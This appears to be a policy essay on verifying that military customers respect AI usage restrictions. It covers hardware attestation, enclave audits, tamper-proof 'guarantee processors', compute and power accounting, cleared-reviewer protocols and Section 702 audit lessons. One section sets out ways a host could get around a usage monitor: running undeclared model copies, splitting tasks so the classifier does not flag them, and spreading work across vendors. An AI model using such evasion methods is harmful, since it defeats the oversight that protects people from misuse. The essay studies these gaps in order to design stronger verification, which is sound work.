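If the hardware is sound, the inspector learns that a genuine chip started the agreed software, which loaded the agreed classifier and settings and produced this answer. The host could not secretly make the monitor more lenient by changing the score at which the classifier flags a request, because that would change the digest of the settings.

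Attestation would also help the host. The Pentagon's remaining fear in the Anthropic litigation was that the company might secretly alter a model before delivery. The military could use an attested digest to confirm that the model in operation is the one it tested, though not that the model is free of hidden behaviour.

A matching digest identifies the software that started, but an attacker who later exploits a bug in that software may leave the digest unchanged. Like a zero-knowledge proof, the digest does not show that the classifier works well or that the log is complete. Nor does it rule out forbidden work on another server. The inspector also has to trust the chip's maker, because anyone with a copy of the signing key could produce a valid statement that software was running when it was not.

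The statement could also leak secrets. A monthly yes/no answer reveals at most 12 bits a year, but a typical digital signature is 512 bits long. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, and a rigged chip could choose that number to hide a few secret bits in the signature. The host could prevent this by requiring a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, and by checking the signature before releasing it. The statement would then reveal nothing new except the answer, because both sides already know the digests and the inspector's random number.

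### A working prototype and its costs

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for a closely related task: to let an auditor test a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the test questions. Both parties first check that the enclave is running the published software, then send it their encrypted files. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases a single overall result. A signed statement ties the result to digests of the model, the test program and the questions, and goes into a public register. A user can later query the model in an enclave and get proof that the reply came from the audited model.

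The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The team had to compress the model to fit it into memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests, and compared the enclave with ordinary machines.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
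|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four ordinary processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four ordinary processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10 per cent. It slightly more than doubled the cost because it required a larger machine, part of which had to stay outside the enclave. Most of the slowness came from using ordinary processors, since the chosen enclaves did not support graphics chips. Altogether, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics chip. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the two kinds of chip without an enclave.)

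At 1.84 tokens a second, one machine could process about 320 log entries of 500 tokens each in a day, while the graphics chip could process about 35,000. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system using graphics chips with confidential-computing features to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. That seems affordable for a monitor that reads only a sample of the log or uses a smaller classifier.

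The prototype shows that two parties who distrust each other can get a signed result from software that neither controls. However, it tests a model on a fixed set of questions, whereas a usage monitor would have to read a log that the host supplies. The parties also have to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave technology. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which maker's statement to believe. This would make it harder to pass off a false result, but it would also make secrets easier to steal, because a single faulty enclave could leak them.

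### When the host owns the building

Cloud customers usually buy confidential computing to protect their data from the server operator. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop even an attacker with physical access. But in 2025 researchers defeated current confidential-computing protections on machines they physically held. The technology may still be useful against a network intruder or a curious administrator, but it is much weaker against an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

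A military host controls the building, the guards and the repair staff, and it can work on a server for months without an outsider knowing. If it obtained the signing key, it could sign a statement that the agreed classifier was running while the server ran something else, or nothing. The inspector would see a correct signature and the expected digests.

This weakness mostly undermines authentication. The log belongs to the host, so the host would break into the monitor to change its output rather than to read the log. The monitor may also hold the provider's secrets, such as the model's weights or forbidden requests planted as tests. If the host could read those requests, it could learn to recognise the tests.

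A cloud company could keep the machines in its own building, so the host wouldn't have custody of them. That might help with a classified cloud deployment like OpenAI's, but the cloud company is likely to be a military contractor too. If the host owns the building, the parties would need to protect the server physically. The seals from the 2009 exercise are an obvious place to start, although some peeled off the walls.

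According to Anderson and colleagues, British weapons scientists had also begun work on an enclosure with optical fibres in its walls. Cutting into it would probably change the light passing through the fibres, even if someone repaired the hole. The scientists were not yet sure this was the best method. An AI server would be harder to seal than a container in storage, because it needs power, cooling and regular repairs.

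Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reached a similar judgement about the hardware as a whole. They list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that somebody still has to design and manufacture. They expect that states could get around checks built into AI chips, or attached to them, until research makes substantial progress. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that software alone is not enough, because there are many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring that has no secure hardware beneath it.

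### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

One proposed design, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a FlexHEG, would put the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" in the same tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can examine all the data and instructions going in and out, as well as some of what happens on the chip. It signs and encrypts statements about what it has observed. Ideally, its design is open for anyone to examine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both adding the hardware to existing machines and building it into new ones.

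The guarantee processor could only report, or it could also enforce rules by blocking certain work. David Dalrymple, who helped develop the idea, requires that outsiders be able to trust the device. In his talk *flexHEG* (2025), he said the machine's owner must also be able to trust it not to help anyone violate the owner's confidentiality. This amounts to a certification requirement, which an ordinary security chip from a single manufacturer may not meet.

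*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a hypothetical military data centre that is completely air-gapped and releases only brief, verifiable statements of compliance. It also gives the example of a biology laboratory that wants to show it is using its chips for ordinary data analysis and not to train a powerful model on dangerous data. An intelligence agency could use the same approach to show that a particular server ran only the agreed model and always sent its requests through the monitor.

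They also suggest that states might use FlexHEGs to show each other that their drones require a human in the loop, though they call this speculative. A device that only reports can't stop a state from ending the reports in the middle of a war. A state could also replace the monitored chip with an unrestricted one. Recognising the task is also hard, since a chip may be unable to detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs. For a data centre that ranks targets, it seems possible to show something more modest, that the system received an officer's signed approval for each target before sending that target to the weapons.

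If the parties wanted enforcement, a FlexHEG could withhold any target that lacked an approval. But a military customer would probably see this as the vendor-controlled switch it already fears, especially if a fault could block a lawful order.

The two sides would still have to agree on a design. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security chips are often not secure enough for this purpose, because manufacturers rush to release them and do not design them to resist a determined state. They also mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The agency belongs to the department that would be the host, so an inspector might reasonably want a chip that neither the department nor its suppliers had designed alone.

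Aarne and Petrie's preferred remedies include an open international design in which the engineers justify every choice. If the sides cannot cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would accept an output only when both processors agreed. The sides could also put one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the security hardware's share of the cost from 5 to 10 per cent, though these figures are only illustrative.

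Inspectors would also test finished devices at random. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one from a batch of a thousand rigged devices. That rate could work for worldwide chip production, but a classified network with 20 monitors would need a much higher one, such as the three in ten in the earlier example.

In 2026 FlexHEGs still seem to be a research project. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post, reports that developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024 and that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million that month, with some further support from ARIA, a British research agency. In February 2025 Dalrymple divided the remaining work into six problems, some of which had no solution. There is no public evidence that a finished FlexHEG has survived a serious attempt to break into it, so a provider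 negotiating a contract now cannot rely on having one.

### Approving updates

A warhead detector can keep the same program for years, but an AI system changes often. Providers release new models, analysts find new ways to word their requests, and engineers fix security flaws. Each change produces a digest that does not match the approved value. Without a way to approve changes, the inspector will soon be unable to tell an ordinary repair from sabotage.

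Aarne and Petrie propose a procedure for updating FlexHEGs under an international agreement. Every member of a small group of approvers, such as the major states, has to sign each update. An update expires after a set time, perhaps three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules indefinitely. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, a majority can extend the current one. Without an extension, the device locks down or reverts to a limited set of functions.

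Requiring joint signatures from the host, the provider and perhaps an independent third party would also work for a military monitor. The lockdown would not suit one, because a provider could then disable a targeting system by withholding its signature. It would be safer to let an expired approval affect only the attestation. The system would continue to work, but its attestations would show that its software lacked current approval.

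The same rule could cover emergencies. The host could install an urgent security patch immediately, and the monthly statement would report an unapproved version until the provider had checked it. The contract could allow 30 days for the check. But a host that installed a new patch every four weeks could run unapproved versions all year without missing a deadline, so the contract should also limit the number of unapproved days per year.

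Replacing the model is fairly simple because the provider made the new one and already has its digest. The host can test it as usual, and the parties need to confirm only that the monitor still receives complete logs. Replacing the classifier needs more care because the new one could miss requests that the old one caught. Before signing, the parties should run both versions on the same planted requests, including some that the developers have never seen, and compare how many each misses.

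Even a minor-looking change to the settings can disable a monitor. Raising the threshold for flagging a request, for example, might cut the number of exceptions to zero even if the classifier stays the same. If the government asked Google to adjust its filters, each adjustment would produce a new digest that somebody would have to approve. Some settings, such as database names, may be secret. The designers should keep those in a separate file that the approved software cannot use to turn off a check, so that an inspector without a clearance can still review everything that affects the answer.

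An update can also give a host a new way to cheat. The host could show that it had installed the new version, then return to the old one. Aarne and Petrie would prevent such rollbacks in the hardware, but that protection would depend on the security of the chip and its enclosure. Signing every answer together with the digest of the software that produced it would also help, because the signature from an uncompromised chip would show when an answer came from the old version.

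Another trick is to secretly extend the approval of an old version after everyone has agreed to replace it. Aarne and Petrie suggest having the approvers' signing devices number each approval in sequence, so that they can't approve two conflicting versions for the same period. With only two or three approvers, requiring all of them to sign extensions too may be enough. The provider should also keep a dated list of every approved digest outside the classified network. If the host later said an old classifier was still approved, the list would show when its approval ended.

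## Checking for use outside the monitored system

An analyst who wants to know which phones were at a protest can still use a computer outside the monitored system, even if the monitor is genuine and both sides have approved its software. Every monthly statement could read "no exceptions found" and still be true, because the statements cover only the monitored system.

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues adapted this distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency to AI. A usage monitor mostly tests correctness. Completeness is harder to verify because the inspector has to show that something does not exist. The Norwegian inspectors faced this problem in 2010, when Torland would not let them count its ten Odin bombs. Even a perfect record of one bomb's dismantlement could not have shown whether an eleventh existed.

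### Is this the system used in operations?

The initialisation problem in warhead verification is whether the box contains a real warhead, and the equivalent for AI is whether the monitored server is the one that analysts use. A host could show the inspector a server with the right software and a plausible stream of routine requests, while sending the real work to another server. Attestation would not reveal this, because it identifies the software on a machine but not the people who use it.

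Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a similar problem with safety tests, in which a country might submit one model for testing and deploy another. They propose running the model in a sealed area of the chip during both testing and deployment, and confirming that the code and weights are the same. This links the test to the deployed model, but checking a usage monitor also requires confirming that it covers the system people actually use. Random selection might help, as with a reference warhead taken from a deployed missile. A person with a clearance could pick working terminals at random, type an agreed harmless request at each, and check whether it appears in the monitor's log. This would expose a simple decoy, but only among the terminals the host discloses.

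Chain of custody is also harder to keep for a model than for a warhead, because someone can copy the weights and leave the original file in place with the same digest. The seals and scans of 2009 were designed to detect something leaving, whereas an inspector checking a model has to know that nobody copied it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring all use of a model requires knowing about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. Baker and colleagues mention encrypting the weights so that only chips with approved security features can read them. On an air-gapped network the host would own those chips, so a provider that keeps control of the weights in a classified cloud is better placed to account for copies.

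Outputs are even harder to track. They emit no radiation, so a detector can't find them the way it can find plutonium under a coat, and somebody can copy out a list of forty names by hand.

### Four ways around a working monitor

The most obvious way to avoid the monitor is to run an undeclared copy of the model. Staff with access to the weights could copy them to a server in a more secret part of the network and run the protest search there. The copy would keep its refusal training but have no monitor. If anyone can download the model, staff wouldn't need to take the weights from the declared system.

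The integrator's software can also change what reaches the monitor. Suppose it finds the phones at the protest with an ordinary database search and gives each phone an arbitrary number. It then sends the model only a request to group some "tracks" by where they stop at night. The request never mentions phones, so the monitor is unlikely to flag it. The engineers may not intend to deceive anyone, since they often split large jobs for speed and replace identifiers for privacy. One remedy is to log each job where the integrator's software assembles it and give all the resulting requests the same job number. The software would then be part of the declared system, with its own approved digest, and the integrator would have to let someone examine what it may consider a trade secret.

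A permitted output can later be put to a forbidden use. An army unit might reasonably ask for a summary of a demonstration outside its base. If it passes the summary to an agency that uses it to track the organisers, the log will still show a truthful request and a permitted answer. The rules could require a record whenever an output leaves the system, but that record would cover only the first recipient. Use in weapons is easier to check because a target has to enter the weapon system somewhere. Checking for an officer's decision at that point would work whatever route the target had taken.

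The remaining way is to use another vendor's model, and the Pentagon has been moving its classified work to other vendors all year.

### The Pentagon's change of vendors

On September 10, 2026, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work on Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected to finish the move by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago". Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company changes so often.

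If Anthropic had been running a perfect monitor on Claude that summer, by September it could have truthfully reported that Maven's users were not breaking its usage restrictions, because they were no longer using Claude. But it could not have learned from the monitor how Maven's users chose targets.

Whether the use of other vendors' models is a gap depends on who is checking. Anthropic's restrictions cover only Anthropic's models, so a government that uses Grok for a task Anthropic forbids has not broken them. A provider that cares only about its own contract can therefore ignore the other models. But a member of Congress who wants to know whether the military compiles dossiers on Americans would learn very little from one vendor's report that it found no violations. Having several models also makes it easier to hide a task, because the integrator's software can split it into parts that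 look harmless and send each part to a different vendor's model.

Cloud companies have a similar problem with customers who want to evade limits on computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that such customers could spread their work across several providers, and that audits would probably need a platform on which the providers share information. Rival AI companies could not easily share information about secret military work. A single monitor at the point where requests leave the integrator's software, before they reach any vendor's model, would be more practical. The government could then change vendors without building a new monitor.

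However, the vendors have agreed to different terms. Google's contract reportedly allows any lawful government purpose, so a use that counts as an exception under one contract may be permitted under another. A shared monitor would have to record the same facts for every model, such as whether a search about an American was approved, and then apply each contract's rules separately.

### Accounting for a data centre's work

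A shared monitor still sees only the requests that pass through it. To find out what else the computers are doing, an inspector could try to account for all the work of a data centre. Baker and colleagues set out how states might do this under a treaty on AI. They divide verification into four tasks:

1. Check that the declared work took place as described.
2. Check that the declared work followed the rules.
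3. Check that the known computers did no other work on a large scale.
4. Check that there are no large, undeclared collections of AI chips.

A host that wants to cheat will target the inspector's weakest task, so the chance of catching it is roughly the inspector's chance of success at that task. The usage monitor handles the second task and, with attestation, much of the first. The other two tasks concern undeclared computing.

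The framework has six layers, each meant to cover all four tasks largely independently of the others. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three are technical: network taps, physical sensors and features inside the AI chips.

The on-chip layer extends attestation to every job. Approved software on each AI chip signs a certificate that identifies the job's model, code and data. The chip also keeps a count of jobs that only the approved software can change, so the inspector can tell if the host has deleted a certificate. If the count is 5,000 and the host produces 4,990 certificates, ten are missing. This layer gives the inspector the closest view of what a chip does, but it depends on the chip's security, and millions of insecure chips might need replacing. Recognising model weights and data that the host has disguised is also an unsolved software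 problem.

Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the traffic between servers or chips. The inspector's software compares the sample with the declared work. A tap copying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Tapping the links between individual chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. The central step is to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, and Baker and colleagues list this as unsolved.

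*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting the tap in a simpler place, the data centre's boundary. A gateway records a hash and a time for everything that goes in or out, and the host must later show that its declared work matches those hashes. This could help show that the log is complete, which a zero-knowledge proof cannot do. If a request passed through the gateway and the host left it out of the log, the request's hash would have no matching entry. The design is still schematic, and it deliberately does not address whether the declared work is allowed. The gateway would also not record a request typed at a keyboard inside the boundary.

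### Adding up the chip-hours

The sensor layer relies on compute accounting, which compares the computing done with the amount the declared work should have needed. A cloud company can start by working out the computing done from its own records. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, it would multiply the chips' peak speed by their number, the time they were active and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieved). An inspector who doesn't trust those records could use electricity meters to find out how long the chips were running.

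Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, a total of 720,000 chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The host declares work that required 10²⁴ operations. The number of chip-hours this work accounts for depends on the utilisation the inspector assumes.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours the declared work needed | Chip-hours left unexplained | Equivalent number of chips running all month |
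|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 694,000 | 26,000 | 35 |
| 45% | 617,000 | 103,000 | 143 |
| 50% | 556,000 | 164,000 | 228 |

If the inspector assumes 40 per cent utilisation and the host's engineers have secretly reached 50 per cent, the host can hide the work of nearly 200 chips. Assuming 50 per cent to prevent this would make an honest host with less skilled engineers appear to be hiding the work of 228. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation in practice ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, so the inspector would need a good model of each kind of work.

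The inspector also has to check that the host did the declared work, since the host could pad its declaration to hide other work. One method is to rerun a random sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. A rerun of honestly declared work can still produce different text, for instance because the model chooses some words at random or because the chips add numbers in a different order. Recording the random seeds and how the host grouped its requests would remove some of these differences, and using whole-number arithmetic would remove others.

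Rerunning the declared work also makes power measurements more informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates an upper limit on hidden computing from a record of power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) notes that this limit becomes much tighter when the inspector can rerun the declared work.

Kimpson also tested whether electric current can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. A probe clamped around part of the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle. A program learned what the current looked like during this work and flagged anything different. On the test day, the chip also ran 188 episodes of undeclared model training during the declared work, each lasting between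 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The program detected every episode, typically within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are impressive for a sensor that has no access to the data. But the test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the ones in military use, and the methods of hiding the training were not adapted to the detector. The monitor also depends on a reference recording that nobody has tampered with, a weakness Kimpson compares to the one templates have in warhead verification. Adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor still caught ordinary training and raised no extra false alarms, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem.

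None of these devices can find a data centre that the inspector does not know about. Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction and inspecting random samples along the way. But a military customer is unlikely to give an AI company a list of its secret computing sites. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could make the bases targets. However, the two governments did so under treaties that bound them both, and a software supplier has nothing comparable to offer in return.

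### How well this works for a few secret queries

Baker and colleagues limit their framework to activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which is about what it takes to train a leading model. Asking a finished model about a few hundred people takes almost no computing, so it falls outside the framework.

In the Attestable Audits experiments, one graphics chip ran a small model at about 200 tokens a second. At that speed, it could write 500 answers of 400 tokens each in about 17 minutes, or 0.3 chip-hours. A larger model would need more, but even an eight-chip server running all month would use only 5,760 chip-hours. In the example above, 26,000 chip-hours were unexplained under the assumption most favourable to the host. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could hide in the sensors' margins of error.

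A classified network might have few enough servers to put a probe on each chip, which would avoid the errors of measuring a whole building. The probes still could not distinguish a forbidden request from a permitted one. Kimpson detected training because it draws current differently from answering prompts, but a search for protesters and a search for a missing soldier would probably draw current in much the same way if they ran on the same model. The probes might show that somebody had used a server to run a different model, but Kimpson did not test that.

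The on-chip and network layers are more promising on this scale because they can record every job instead of estimating a total. Baker and colleagues think these two layers might be able to verify small deployments by keeping a model contained and making all its uses known. If every request has to pass through one gateway, a single unlogged request leaves the same kind of evidence as a million. The parties would therefore do better to restrict where the model can run and account for every request there than to measure the electricity used by a whole data centre. Even then, these checks would miss an undeclared copy or another vendor's model on a separate server.

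### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The closest public case is Microsoft's investigation of the Israeli military's use of Azure, its cloud service. Azure is not an air-gapped network, so Microsoft had far more information than Anthropic has about Claude on an air-gapped one. In early 2025, employees and members of the public raised concerns about press reports that the military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help, and together they interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents.

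On May 15, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in the conflict. It had also found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service. In the same statement, Microsoft said its reviews could not cover software that customers run on their own servers, where it cannot see how the software is used, or the ministry's government cloud, which ran on contracts with other companies.

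On August 6, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this use. Nine days later, the company opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

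Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* says the investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files. The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and the amount of Azure storage it was using in the Netherlands. These records could support a claim that the military kept a large archive there, but a storage bill cannot show that the archive contains phone calls. Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

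Business records therefore seem more useful for testing a specific allegation than for discovering a violation. Microsoft presumably had some of the same records in May, though it has not said whether the first review looked at them. Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* reports that, according to the company's investigation, staff in Israel had not been transparent with the parent company about how the military used the technology. That would have made a review based on interviews less reliable.

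Arab News also reports that the investigation found a violation of the terms of service. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, is more cautious and repeats that the evidence supported elements of the reporting. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary does not describe any reply.

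The unit seems to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to a later Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft could disable its own services, but it could not tell from its records whether the surveillance had stopped.

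Billing records could still provide an easy check on a classified network. If a vendor charges by the request, the government already has a count of the requests it paid for. A program inside the network could compare that count with the monitor's log and report only whether they matched. If the government had paid for 10 million requests and the log contained 9 million, someone would have to explain the difference. The check would not work if the vendor charged a flat fee, and it would miss an undeclared copy of the model, because that copy would generate no bill.

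## Giving cleared staff and official overseers limited access

An undeclared copy of a model will not appear in billing records, but the people who installed it know it is there. People with security clearances can also read logs that a provider will never see, and can ask an analyst to explain a search. How much they help with verification depends on who employs them, what the host lets them see, and what they may tell people without clearances.

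### OpenAI's people "in the loop"

OpenAI promised that cleared engineers would work alongside the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It says their presence provides additional assurance against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The phrase "in the loop" could mean that researchers read samples of the logs, which would be a real inspection, or that they only advise on how well the model works. OpenAI writes that they will "help improve systems over time", which sounds closer to maintenance. They seem unlikely to approve each sensitive use, since Altman told employees that they do not make operational decisions. OpenAI has not published how many people are involved, whether they read requests, or whom they may tell about a breach.

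A provider's own staff know the model best and are most likely to recognise a request worded to get past a classifier. But an engineer whose job is to help the customer has little reason to look for the customer's breaches, and the company earns money from the contract. A separate review team, or a third party with no stake in the contract, would be more independent.

Any of these reviewers would need a clearance, which the government grants and can withdraw. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision. A host could therefore remove an inconvenient reviewer with little explanation. The contract could make this less tempting by requiring the host to accept a replacement from the provider's list within, for example, 30 days.

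### What a cleared employee may tell the boss

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows a person to see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a "need-to-know". A person has a need-to-know if the executive branch determines that they require that specific information for an authorised government function. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore does not entitle anyone to read a top-secret log. For example, an engineer who maintains a classifier may need its error reports but not the target list that triggered an error.

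Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor may share classified information with its own cleared employees when they need it to perform the contract. The company's senior manager must have a clearance, but the company can formally exclude other directors from access. Even a cleared chief executive might have no right to hear that the customer had broken the company's limits on AI use, because checking compliance with those limits is not obviously part of performing the contract.

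Suppose a cleared researcher sees that an analyst has traced the phones at a protest. The researcher can probably tell a cleared supervisor on the same contract, but neither may tell an uncleared board. The standard nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, requires anyone unsure whether information is classified to check with an authorised official before disclosing it. That official may well work for the department that traced the phones. Even saying "we found a problem" could disclose classified information if it reveals what the network is for, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime.

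The executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, and it encourages people with access to challenge improper classification. These rules are of limited help, because a use can break a usage restriction without breaking the law, and the details of the search may be properly secret. It would be better to decide before deployment what may leave the network. Agencies already write classification guides, which list what is and is not secret about a programme. The guide for an AI system could list a few exact sentences about compliance as unclassified, so that a reviewer could report one of them without asking permission.

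### A protocol for reviewing the log

The managed-access procedures that Britain and Norway practised can be adapted to this job. They are useful even for cleared reviewers, who may have no need to know most of what a log contains. Suppose the host has declared that a second official approved every search about an American before it ran. A monthly review could work like this:

1. **Agreed scope.** An unclassified annex sets out the claim, the systems covered, the number of entries to check, and what counts as a search. It also describes the security measures the reviewers will meet.
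2. **Commitment.** At the end of the month, the host gives the inspector a cryptographic commitment that fixes the log's contents.
3. **Random sample.** Only then does the inspector send the host a random number. An approved program uses it to pick the entries, so the inspector chooses the sample without learning how many searches the unit ran.
4. **Host-controlled room.** The reviewers leave their phones outside. A host employee operates the terminal while they watch, and the program confirms that each entry belongs to the committed log.
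5. **Redaction.** The host hides names, places and sources. The reviewers see the type of search, whether it concerned an American, when it ran, and when the second official approved it. The host gives a reason from an agreed list for anything else it hides.
6. **Joint sign-off.** Both sides sign a classified record that lists their decision on each entry and any disagreement. It stays in the building under two locks, with the reviewers' notes.
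7. **Fixed finding.** On a set date, the reviewers release one of three sentences: they confirmed the claim for the whole sample, they found at least one exception, or they could not complete the review.

Suppose the sample contains 200 searches. The reviewers find 188 with a valid approval, one that a second official approved an hour late, and 11 with too much hidden to judge. They report an exception because of the late approval. If that approval had been on time, they would have to report that they could not complete the review, unless the annex allowed a few unreadable entries. If unreadable entries counted as passes, the host could hide any breach by redacting it, much as Torland could have hidden material under a shroud.

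Several steps respond to problems in the 2010 exercise. The UK-Norway Initiative reports that the security surprised the inspectors, because Torland had not fully described its measures beforehand. The inspection team also had trouble coordinating because it was split between buildings, so all the reviewers should work in one room. Both sides lost sight of the seals during the exercise. A selected log entry is easier to protect, since the commitment would expose any later change.

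In the same account, the initiative described its inspection as a hybrid of a scheduled visit and a "challenge" inspection, which responds to a suspicion. An AI agreement could allow both. The inspector might have two challenge reviews a year, each of a week the inspector chooses, perhaps after a press report. The number should stay small because the combined answers could reveal a secret.

### What audits of FBI searches found

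The best public evidence on this kind of review comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, so the government also collects messages from Americans who write to them. FBI staff may search part of the collection for an American's name or phone number if they have a specific factual reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence.

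Until 2023 the Justice Department checked only samples of the FBI's searches. It usually covered 20 to 30 field offices and about 90 days of searches in each, and some small offices went four years between audits, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Even these partial checks found serious problems. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme in secret, found that the FBI's search procedures, as applied, violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. The Justice Department's Inspector General traces many improper searches to "batch jobs", in which a user runs many search terms at once. Reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021.

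One mistake in a batch of 50 phone numbers makes all 50 searches count as improper. A single analyst who had misunderstood the rules also raised the FBI's error rate for December 2023 to May 2024 from 1.61 per cent to 5.29 per cent. An AI agreement would have to specify whether to count each request, each task or a person's whole day of work as one exception.

An April 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each FBI search of Section 702 data about an American in advance, except in emergencies. Seven FBI auditors now review these searches every week, and the Justice Department must audit each search within 180 days. The department's auditors read the search term, the date, the user's name and the written justification. The number of searches fell from 2,964,643 in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches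 of Americans’ data last year* (2026). Most of the fall came before the law. In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that users had to opt in to searching Section 702 data rather than opt out.

In the first year under the new law, 98.66 per cent of the audited searches complied with the rules. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, gives a rate of 98.9 per cent. At those rates, 80 to 100 of the searches in 2025 would have broken a rule.

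These percentages cover only the searches that the FBI had identified as about Americans. In August 2024, the Justice Department learned of a filtering tool whose searches the FBI did not count or track. The Brennan Center describes this failure as a systemic violation of the new law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed only what the original search had already found. They may be right, but nobody can work out how often FBI employees used the filter. An AI log would have the same gap if an analyst could load a file in one recorded request and then ask uncounted follow-up questions about the people in it.

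The Justice Department's inspector general, the surveillance court and the privacy board's staff all concluded that the FBI's searches had become more compliant. But all three relied heavily on the Justice Department's audits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

The audits may also have discouraged legitimate work. Justice Department officials suggested that paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline were stopping some FBI staff from running searches they should run. The department had anecdotal reports of staff reading through the data by hand instead. Analysts under a burdensome AI review might likewise turn to an unmonitored tool, which is a good reason to keep the review short and treat honest mistakes leniently.

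### How long the public waited

The surveillance court's opinion on the filter is dated March 18, 2025. The government released a redacted version, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), on September 12, almost six months after the ruling and about 13 months after the Justice Department learned of the tool. On February 20, 2025, the court refused to approve a new counternarcotics programme, and that decision also took about six months to become public, according to dates in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*.

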